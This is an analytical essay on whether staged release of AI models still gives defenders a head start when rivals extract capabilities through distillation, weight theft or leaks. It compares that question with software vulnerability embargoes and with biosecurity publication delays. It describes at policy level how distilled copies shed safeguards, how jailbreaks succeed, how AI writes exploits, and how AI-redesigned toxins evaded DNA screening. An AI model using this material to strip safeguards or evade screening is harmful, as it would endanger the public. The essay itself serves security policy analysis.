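# Does staged release of AI models still buy time for safety when capabilities are extracted within hours?

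## What staged release is for and how extraction works against it

Staged release means making a new AI model available to successively wider groups instead of to everyone at once. The delay gives the developer time to discover what can go wrong and other people time to prepare. That time may now be worth less, because outsiders start copying a new model almost as soon as they can reach it. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that when it released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

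A staged release starts with a restricted stage, when only chosen people or organisations have access, and ends with general release, when anyone, or any paying customer, can use the model. The term goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. At each stage OpenAI published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Most of the strongest models today are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access.

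The phrase "staged release" no longer has an exact meaning for closed models, as Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out in *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company may release a weaker version before the full one, admit a small number of users first, or admit everyone but leave out functions such as fine-tuning, which lets a customer train the model further. In each case the company keeps the weights private, so it can still undo a mistake by closing an account or switching off the service. It cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, describes open weights as impossible to contain once released.

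### Learning and the head start

OpenAI's staged release in 2019 had two purposes. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), the time between releases of different model sizes let OpenAI study a smaller model before deciding about a larger one. OpenAI also hoped this time would help researchers and the public adapt. Extraction harms these two purposes in different ways.

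Staged release lets a developer learn about problems from limited use while it can still reverse a mistake. The developer sees which requests get past its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use) and repairs them before wider release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access so that auditors can share unflattering results without fear of losing theirs. A company can learn a good deal about its model even while somebody else is copying it. But copying takes away the chance to reverse a mistake, because a filter that the company tightens on day 40 does nothing to a copy that a rival builds from answers it collected on day 20.

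A head start is the time defenders have with a capability before attackers have something comparable. Software security offers the clearest model. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor so that it can be fixed before it becomes public. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the usual allowance is 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), coordinated disclosure works as long as attackers do not already know of the flaw and the vendor can patch it before anyone else finds it. Attackers must also take longer to turn the published patch into an exploit, a working method of attack, than users take to update.

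Landolt and colleagues then ask what happens when the attacker and defender get their skill from the same AI model. They treat the contest as a race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Each week, each side attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. The average number of weeks a side needs is the sum, over its steps, of one divided by the probability of success.

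Their figures for two successive Anthropic models show why the gap matters. Anthropic gave the stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first to selected partners so that they could look for flaws in software. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to produce a working exploit, while a defender needs about ten to ship a patch, which users then take up to nine more weeks to install. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks, so the defender ships the patch first. The defender finishes first only with early access to the better model. Giving it to everybody speeds up both sides but leaves the attacker ahead, and the attacker is also ahead if nobody has it.

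For this pair of models, the calculation gives a recommended restricted stage of 24 weeks. I would not rely on that number, and neither should a company, because its probabilities came from a panel of five expert personas, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the recommended stage is half as long when the calculation includes one flaw instead of two.

The calculation also assumes that attackers get no access until the stage ends, so it measures the value of a restricted stage that does not leak.

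Defenders can use a head start for more than running the new model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* suggests using it, for example, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare power grid operators for new kinds of attack. A clear forecast of what attackers will soon be able to do may be enough to guide this work. Toner says the buffer always runs out because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of building the best model keeps rising. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later.

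### How a capability gets out

Extraction, or harvesting, means taking a capability out of its developer's control. When it fully succeeds, the extractor has a usable copy, meaning a version that works without the developer's permission.

Taking the weights is the most complete form of extraction. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which makes theft awkward but possible, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The thief gets the whole model without paying for the research or training, and can modify it. A leak has the same effect. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and meant to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Limiting a download to approved people is weak protection, since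 any of them can pass the file on.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not require access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that when a rival does this without permission, it bypasses the security companies have built around their weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, says the quality of the result depends partly on how many outputs the rival collects and how much computing power it has for training. The copy may gain the original's skills without its safeguards. Other developers can then distil from the copy, so one successful extraction can spread those skills to many of them.

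Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese laboratories' progress. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, holds that the rapid advances of the laboratories it accuses depend in significant part on it. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot copy a whole model, only speed up or replace some phases of training, and that it is probably not the main reason Chinese companies keep up. CNAS considers the threat serious enough to act on but concedes that nobody outside the laboratories can measure the gain, since that would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. The answer matters for staged release because withholding a model delays rivals very little if they would have matched it at nearly the same time anyway.

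Some people want a model's capability without its safeguards, and they don't need to extract a copy to get it. Anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. Users of a closed model have to find requests that get past the safeguards, which skilled attackers managed about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The developer can at least notice these attackers and cut off their access.

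People get unauthorised accounts by opening them under false names, renting them from resellers or borrowing them from legitimate users. These accounts provide only access, but they can let unapproved people use a model while its release is still restricted. As Solaiman notes, a developer cannot fully see whether approved users share their passwords or screens.

Independent development can also end a head start, without any extraction. Solaiman and colleagues conceded in 2019 that motivated people could reproduce GPT-2 whether or not OpenAI released it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better access than attackers, likewise acknowledges that adversaries can use open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or build their own. The head start is usually measured by the capability lag, the number of months an open-weight model takes to match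 a closed model's measured level. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put this lag at less than a year.

### From first access to use

An attacker using distillation has to gain access, collect material, build a usable copy and then use it. Reports of extraction "within hours" usually measure the first step. MiniMax already had accounts and prompts, so the 24 hours measure how quickly it could redirect them to a new target. It still had not released the model it was training.

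Other routes shorten or skip some of these steps. Anyone with enough hardware can use leaked weights the day they get them, because there is nothing left to collect or train. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that the time needed to turn a software patch into an exploit has dropped from days or weeks to hours. But an exploit is a small program, while copying a frontier model through extraction requires a training run, so "within hours" can describe just the start of a long process.

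Suppose a company releases a model to a restricted group on day 0 and to everyone on day 90. Outsiders begin extraction one day after they get access, spend 30 days collecting outputs and 60 days training, and have a copy ready on day 181. If the company had released the model to everyone on day 0, the copy would have been ready on day 91, so staging delays the copy by 90 days.

Suppose instead that someone gets into the restricted stage and starts collecting on day 1. The copy is ready on day 91, as it would have been without staging, so the gain is zero. Or suppose that no one gets into the restricted stage to collect, but an independent developer reaches the same capability on day 120 and makes it available to everyone. Staging then gains 29 days, from day 91 to day 120. The table adds two variations.

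| What happens | Capability available, with staging | Capability available, without staging | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction starts after general release | Day 181 | Day 91 | 90 |
| Extraction starts on day 1, inside the restricted stage | Day 91 | Day 91 | 0 |
| Extraction starts on day 45, inside the restricted stage | Day 135 | Day 91 | 44 |
| An independent developer arrives on day 120 | Day 120 | Day 91 | 29 |
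| Extraction starts after general release; collection and training take 9 days in all | Day 100 | Day 10 | 90 |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that faster copying after general release cuts the time defenders would have had without staging from 91 days to 10, but does not reduce the time staging adds. Nearly all of their head start now comes from the restricted stage. Staging loses its value when extraction begins before general release, or when someone else develops the same capabilities independently.

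In practice, an intruder has less cover in a restricted stage with few users, so collection may be slow. If it took 60 days instead of 30, an intruder who started on day 1 would have a copy on day 121, and staging would still have gained 30 days. But attackers do not always need a copy. From day 90 they can use the original like any other customer, and if its safeguards fail against them, the defenders' head start is about 90 days rather than 181.

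### When staging would be superfluous

Stein-Perlman only weakly supports staged release of closed models. He wrote in 2024 that few releases advanced the frontier by much, and that small advances hardly need to be phased in. He also thought a laboratory wouldn't need a restricted stage if it tested thoroughly enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, left a margin in case the tests missed something, made its safeguards hard to break, and monitored both users' requests and their fine-tuning data. His impression was that no laboratory did all of this very well, so staging could still be useful.

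He tentatively made a modest request, that laboratories first release a frontier model without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Alternatively, they could limit fuller access to trusted users, or to few enough others that the laboratory can monitor them closely and does. He ranked this below most other things he wanted from laboratories, but expected it to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

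The premise about small steps is weaker than it was. Landolt and colleagues estimate that the weekly chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit rose from 0.14 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.26 with Mythos Preview, in a single release. The argument about the careful laboratory is stronger, but it concerns learning and the misuse of the laboratory's own service. Even excellent safeguards on the original do not restrict a copy that lacks them or slow down an independent developer. Even a laboratory that met all of Stein-Perlman's conditions could have reason to give defenders early access.

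Whether a particular delay bought anything comes down to four questions:

- How long did the developer hold back general access?
- How soon did extraction begin?
- When did outsiders have a usable copy?
- What had defenders achieved by then?

The length of the hold-back is usually on record. The recorded start of extraction is often only the date somebody noticed it, so the true start may be earlier. The date of a usable copy can be even harder to establish when the extractor has no reason to announce it. A list of partners with early access is poor evidence of defenders' progress, and counts of the flaws those partners found and fixed are better. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) draws such counts from public vulnerability records.

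## Software flaws attacked within hours of a patch

In software security, people have long told a few others about a danger before telling everyone, and few other fields have such good records of how long the head start lasts. In coordinated disclosure, the restricted stage is when only the vendor and a few others know of a flaw, and general release comes when the vendor publishes the fix. The start dates of both stages are usually on record. Several companies also run decoy servers to catch attacks, so the date of the first known attack is often public too.

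### From private report to installed fix

After the finder reports the flaw privately, everyone who knows about it agrees to an embargo, keeping it secret while the vendor confirms the report, writes a fix and tests it. The vendor may also bring in other companies whose products contain the same code. It then publishes the fix, usually with a short description and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the industry's public catalogue. Until users install the fix, their systems are as vulnerable as before, and many more people know about the flaw.

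A published fix helps attackers by showing them where to look. They can compare the program before and after the update to see which lines changed, work out what the old lines allowed, and then write an exploit without searching the rest of the code. A vague description from the vendor does little to hide the flaw in open-source software, where anyone can read every change.

The best-known version of the 90-day allowance comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. If a vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details anyway, but if the vendor meets it, users get the extra 30 days to install the fix. According to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*, the extra month is meant to get businesses to patch while reducing opportunistic attacks.

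In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing that a report exists within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the vendor, the product, the filing date and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that fixes often get stuck between companies. For example, the maker of a chip driver may have repaired its code while the phone manufacturers that use the driver have not yet passed the repair on. An early notice lets those manufacturers ask about the repair sooner.

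Willis says the notices don't help attackers because they contain no technical details. The security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). The entries are broad. For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page for November 2026 lists a report to Apple about "Image Frameworks", filed on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027. An attacker can infer from this that the product contains at least one serious flaw, which most attackers would have assumed anyway. The hint is more useful to someone who can have an AI model search the whole product cheaply.

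### React2Shell, day by day

React is a free software library that many websites use to build their pages. In late 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson discovered that one of its server components let anyone run code on the server without a password. The flaw, known as CVE-2025-55182 or React2Shell, has the maximum severity score of 10. Its embargo was far shorter than 90 days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
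| 29 November 2025 | Davidson reports the flaw privately to Meta |
| 30 November | Meta's security researchers confirm it and start on a fix with the React team |
| 1 December | The fix exists, and the React team begins working with hosting providers and other software projects |
| 3 December | React publishes the fix and discloses the flaw |
| Within hours | Amazon and Cloudflare observe attempted attacks |
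| 4 December | A working exploit is public |
| 5 December | Davidson publishes his own exploit code, and the US government lists the flaw as under attack |
| 11 December | React discloses two more flaws in the same components |

The dates up to 3 December come from React (2025). CJ Moses of Amazon attributes the first attempts to groups linked to China, and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* also reports scanning and attacks within hours. Davidson says in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that a real public exploit began circulating after about 30 hours. This fits the account in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) by the security firm Rapid7, which confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December that a public exploit worked.

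The private stage lasted four days, and a fix existed for the last two. The React team spent those two days helping hosting companies, which run websites for other people, set up temporary protections. These gave the companies' customers some defence when the flaw became public, even if they had done nothing themselves, but React warned them not to rely on it. The makers of Next.js, a popular framework built on React, also had updated versions ready on 3 December, so site owners could install them at once.

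People who ran the software on their own servers learned of the flaw at the same moment as the attackers and had only a few hours to install the update. Some may not have realised they needed it because, according to React, an app could be vulnerable even if its programmers had never written any of the server functions in question. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team, JPCERT/CC, describes what could happen to those who were late. Several separate groups broke into one victim within a short period, and attackers defaced its website in at least one of the intrusions.

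Attempts in the first hours are weaker evidence than break-ins, since some early attackers may have been sending code that did not work. But even if they all had a working exploit at once, the embargo was still useful. If Davidson had published his discovery on 29 November, attackers could have started then, before a fix was available. The embargo delayed their start by four days, and defenders had a fix by then.

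Researchers trying to get around the fix found two more flaws, which React disclosed on 11 December. One could expose a program's source code and the other could knock a site offline, but neither let an attacker run code on the server. Site owners who had updated promptly the week before had to update again.

### Embargoes that leaked

React2Shell stayed secret until the fix was ready, but an embargo in May 2026 failed on its first day. It covered Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of the machine. Linux distributions, the organisations that package the system for users, had agreed to keep it secret for five days while they prepared their fixes.

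According to Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*, the embargo on Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel, was to last until 12 May. On 7 May a developer called Trevor, who was studying a related flaw, recognised the weakness from public changes to the kernel's code. The researcher who had found Dirty Frag then published a working exploit, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. No distribution had a patch ready, The Decoder reports, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

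Administrators could protect their systems by switching off the affected parts of the kernel. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* explains that this also disabled a shared file system and IPsec, which many organisations use to encrypt network traffic. The distributions had wanted the five days so that users would not have to choose between losing these features and remaining vulnerable.

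In October 2026, word of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large part of the web, also got out early. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush to patch them. On 17 October, four days before disclosure, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws from an address on an anonymising network. Moses does not identify the sender, who may have heard of the flaws through a leak or found them independently. The details then leaked a day before the planned announcement, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026).

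Even so, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity did not begin until shortly after the patches came out. The embargo had failed against at least one outsider, but it apparently kept most of them away. Arghire also notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so publishing a fix did not end the danger for them.

Defences can reach people in stages too. When WordPress, the most common software for running websites, patched a critical flaw on 17 July 2026, attacks began within hours. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) says the company gave its paying customers a firewall rule against the attack the same day, while users of its free product got it on 16 August. Free users could install WordPress's own update at once, but anyone who delayed lacked the rule's protection for a month.

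### How long attackers usually take

These were all severe flaws in very common software, the kind attackers most want, so they are a poor guide to how quickly the average flaw is attacked. Two security companies publish broader measurements.

Mandiant, which belongs to Google and investigates break-ins, estimates the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives this average as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2025. A negative time means the attack came before the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the 2025 figure to mean that attacks routinely come before the patch. The average alone cannot show how routinely, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months would lower it a lot. For example, if attackers first used one flaw 40 days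 before its patch and two others 9 and 10 days after theirs, the average would be minus 7 days, although two of the three attacks came after the patch.

VulnCheck tracks the share of known exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day the CVE record appeared. That share rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to about 29 percent in 2025, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026). It fell back to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. Over the same period, however, the median time from publication to evidence of an attack dropped from 120 days to 80.

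| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: average days from patch to first attack | 63 | −1 | −7 | no figure |
| VulnCheck: share attacked by the day of publication | no figure | 23.6% | about 29% | 23.4% |
| VulnCheck: median days from publication to evidence of attack | no figure | no figure | 120 | 80 |

The companies count from different events and look at different sets of flaws, so a median of 80 days does not contradict an average of minus 7. Both figures leave out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. VulnCheck's data suggest that attackers were already exploiting nearly a quarter of the attacked flaws by the time most defenders heard of them. An embargo cannot give defenders a head start over attackers who already know about a flaw. But for half of the attacked flaws in VulnCheck's data, the first evidence of an attack came 80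 days or more after publication, which is plenty of time to install an update.

Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in Garrity's comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. Meanwhile, the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent over the previous six months.

### AI-written exploits and the flaws nobody attacks

AI models can now do much of the work of turning a public description of a software flaw into an attack. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that starts from a flaw's public record, sets up a copy of the vulnerable software, writes an exploit and checks that it works. The system succeeded on 428 of 841 flaws published in 2024 and 2025, or 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The models it used are now more than a year old. The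 Decoder describes a researcher's demonstration in which AI turned a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, but a single demonstration doesn't establish a typical time.

The supply of exploit code has grown as a result. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, an increase of 16.5 percent in its coverage. It links much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which is misleading or does not work. Kutscher, whose team investigates break-ins, does not consider AI the direct cause of those in 2025. Most still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures.

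Attackers also ignore nearly all flaws. Garrity counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in those months. The ratio had been 2.7 percent in late 2023. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that attackers still used about 1.4 percent of them.

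This ratio only approximates the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw, because some of the 495 were older flaws and attackers may start using some of the new ones next year or later. Garrity says it is too early to know whether attacks will catch up with the number of published flaws. 1.4 percent of 100,000 is still 1,400, more than many organisations can deal with quickly.

Attackers use flaws found with the help of AI at about the same rate as other flaws. Of the 1,061 AI-assisted finds in Garrity's data, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent. His count covers only published flaws, so it leaves out most of the backlog of flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. Garrity concludes that the danger of AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence. His data support that conclusion for the first half of 2026, but they are weaker as a forecast because few attackers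 had access to the strongest models in those months.

The overall share can be low even when some flaws are attacked within hours, because attackers are selective. They prefer flaws in common software that they can reach over the internet and use without a password, and React2Shell met all these conditions. Content management systems, such as WordPress, accounted for a third of the newly attacked flaws in Garrity's count. When exploits were expensive to write, cost was one reason to leave a flaw alone. At three dollars per exploit, attackers leave most flaws alone because they have little use for them or have easier ways in.

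### The dispute over disclosure

Researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether anyone should withhold information about software flaws at all. Supporters of full disclosure want the finder to publish everything immediately, so that users can protect themselves, if necessary by switching the software off, and the vendor cannot bury the report. They add that attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy only keeps the victims from learning about it. This argument has some force, because attackers use many flaws before a patch exists.

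Others would prefer never to publish the details, because publication reveals the flaw to many people who would not have found it themselves, and many users are slow to install fixes. But permanent secrecy works only if nobody else finds the flaw, and it removes one of the vendor's main reasons to pay for a repair. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that gives the vendor a limited time to fix the flaw before the details are published.

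Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested parts of this argument in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT, a US coordination centre for security reports, and from the security site SecurityFocus. They found that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also moved faster on more severe flaws. This is good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, and it helps explain why Project Zero insists on a fixed date.

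Releasing a patch can also increase attacks by revealing the flaw it fixes. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used data from decoy computers to compare attacks on secret, published and patched flaws. Attacks on a flaw that the public had not known about spiked after the vendor patched it and then gradually declined, while attacks on an already public flaw fell after a patch. Researchers could therefore measure this danger twenty years before React2Shell.

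*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) weighs the two effects in a mathematical model. Without a deadline, vendors in the model patch later than is best for society, because their customers bear much of the damage. A deadline corrects this if it leaves enough time to write the patch. How long a flaw should stay secret depends heavily on how soon attackers would find it on their own. If AI speeds up independent discovery, the case for a long embargo weakens.

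### Changes to the rules in 2026

The Linux kernel's developers reached that conclusion in May 2026. In the kernel documentation, *Security bugs* now says that people who find a flaw with the help of AI must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report the same AI-found flaw at once, often on the same day. The finder may announce the flaw openly but should not publish the code that triggers it, which maintainers can ask for in private.

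Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had proposed the rule on 6 May in emails with the kernel developer Willy Tarreau. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, agreed that it would help the security team a lot, though he had reservations. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that later that month Torvalds called the team's private mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers were running the same tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws. The rule therefore saves the maintainers work, and it also reflects their view that these flaws don't stay secret.

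One participant in the *Documentation* discussion objected that being able to find a flaw is different from knowing about it. Anyone could already search open-source code for flaws, but announcing one alerts many people who would never have looked. Who is right depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaw during the embargo. The many duplicate reports show that well-meaning researchers often do, and attackers can use the same tools. Nobody has a count of how often attackers find a flaw before the embargo ends.

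Other projects had similar doubts. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, who was "sorely tempted" to stop embargoing anything found with a language model. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, writes that the Linux kernel project and the makers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, apparently agree. Project Zero kept its 90 days. Many of the products it examines, including Apple's, are largely closed, so outsiders cannot watch a fix being developed the way Trevor did with Dirty Frag.

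The US government has focused on the last step, installing patches. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and allowed them to put off the rest. A flaw is most urgent if there is evidence of attacks, attackers can automate them, the damage could be severe and the affected system is open to the internet. Agencies must fix such flaws within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. They have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. Inside Privacy reports that CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them.

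The order makes good use of the fact that attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. An agency that doesn't treat every update as an emergency can install the urgent ones faster. But the order cannot help in the hours before an agency acts, and the attacks on React2Shell began within hours.

### Where the comparison with AI models holds

Giving a new AI model to selected companies first is similar to what the React team did with its hosting providers. In both cases, the companies with early access can protect many people who don't have it. Leaks and independent discovery can cut either arrangement short.

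The comparison is weaker for fixes, because no update can disable a copied AI model. Once a site owner installs React's update, React2Shell no longer works on that site, however many people have the exploit. But anyone with a copy of a model that is good at finding flaws can use it on other programs after defenders have repaired the first, so defenders can only strengthen the possible targets. Shevlane and Dafoe made a related point in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), warning against applying disclosure habits from software security to AI research.

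AI developers can still withdraw a closed model until someone makes a usable copy. This gives them one advantage over software vendors, because nobody can withdraw the details of a flaw.

The 90-day deadline is also a poor guide to how long to hold back an AI model. It gives one vendor time to make one repair, and everyone can tell when the repair is done. Holding back a model for 90 days gives many organisations time to find and repair flaws that nobody has listed yet, and some will take longer than that to install the updates.

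## Holding back biology papers and data

Biologists sometimes have to decide whether to publish research that could help somebody start an epidemic. They can delay a paper or leave out details, much as software researchers do under coordinated disclosure. But a software vendor can usually fix a flaw within weeks of a private report, whereas it may be impossible to develop a vaccine or treatment that quickly. A dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 tested what a delay could achieve when there was no fix to develop.

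### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams then altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

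US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research others could misuse, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing them without the details that would let someone repeat the work. According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the board feared that terrorists might use the details and that more laboratories would take up the work, making an accidental release more likely. The board had no power over the journals, but they held the papers back anyway, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

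| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier describes his results at a conference in Malta |
| December 2011 | The board asks the journals to leave out details |
| January 2012 | Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues pause such experiments for 60 days |
| February 2012 | The World Health Organization brings experts together to discuss the studies |
| 29 March 2012 | The US government issues a policy on research that others could misuse |
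| 30 March 2012 | The board reverses itself and recommends publication |
| 2 May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |
| January 2013 | The researchers end their pause, after a year |
| February 2013 | The US health department issues rules for funding such experiments |

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) gives the history of the pause and the rules. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) gives the date of the *Nature* paper, and the blog emptywheel (2012) gives the date of the *Science* paper. Fouchier's paper took longer partly because the Dutch government was using export controls to stop him from submitting his revision, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

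The board's request therefore delayed one paper by about five months and the other by about six. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) traces the controversy to Fouchier's conference talk, so three months before the request, other virologists already knew that the experiment had worked.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board changed its mind. Both teams had clarified their results and revised their papers, and officials had given the board unpublished data and a classified briefing. Most members now thought the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that American censorship would damage international cooperation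 on flu. The board backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately. They also doubted that defenders could make much use of it soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. The majority's answer to that second point was weaker, since it mostly described benefits that further research might confirm.

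So the delay mainly helped the board learn what the teams had made. In December it had judged the experiments from early drafts, and by March it had a more accurate account. There is no sign that defenders gained a vaccine or better surveillance in those months. The delay also can't be measured against a first attack, as was possible with React2Shell, because there is no record of one.

Redaction failed partly because nobody had a way to give the full details to authorised researchers. The original plan, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, was to print shortened papers and share the details with those researchers separately. Holtcamp reports that one board member, Ken Berns, blamed the failure on the lack of a way to do this. Both the majority and the dissenters told the government that it urgently needed one.

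The policy of 29 March covered federally funded research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an experiment seemed likely to have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, the funding agency had to consider the risks before paying for it. Epstein points out that the policy would have caught the bird flu experiments when they were proposed, but also that it revived a recommendation the board had made in 2007. Stricter rules in February 2013 required officials above the funding agency to confirm, among other things, that the virus could arise in nature and that no safer experiment would answer the same question.

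The public row probably did more to prompt these rules than the missing pages did, since the stricter set appeared eight months after *Science* had printed everything. The researchers' pause was better suited to the purpose because it stopped people from producing new results of the same kind while officials wrote the rules, whereas the journals' delay only postponed the spread of existing results. All the later American policies that Epstein reviews, up to 2024, are also meant to catch dangerous work before it starts, although they apply only to government-funded research.

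### AI-redesigned toxins and the companies that print DNA

Eleven years after the bird flu papers, another group of researchers found something dangerous, but this time defenders could write a patch. Laboratories order custom DNA from synthesis companies, many of which run screening software that compares each order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens. Screening is one of the few ways to stop a dangerous design on a computer from becoming a physical substance.

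In autumn 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign ricin, a potent poison, so that screening software no longer recognised it. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a summary on Horvitz's website, dates their first internal report to 27 October 2023. Horvitz told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, advised them at the workshop not to distribute the paper (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025).

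Some of the screening programs failed worse than others. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies told The Tech that his team's program caught almost none of 10,000 redesigned versions of a toxin. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, is milder, reporting that not all the tools they tested could detect such sequences reliably.

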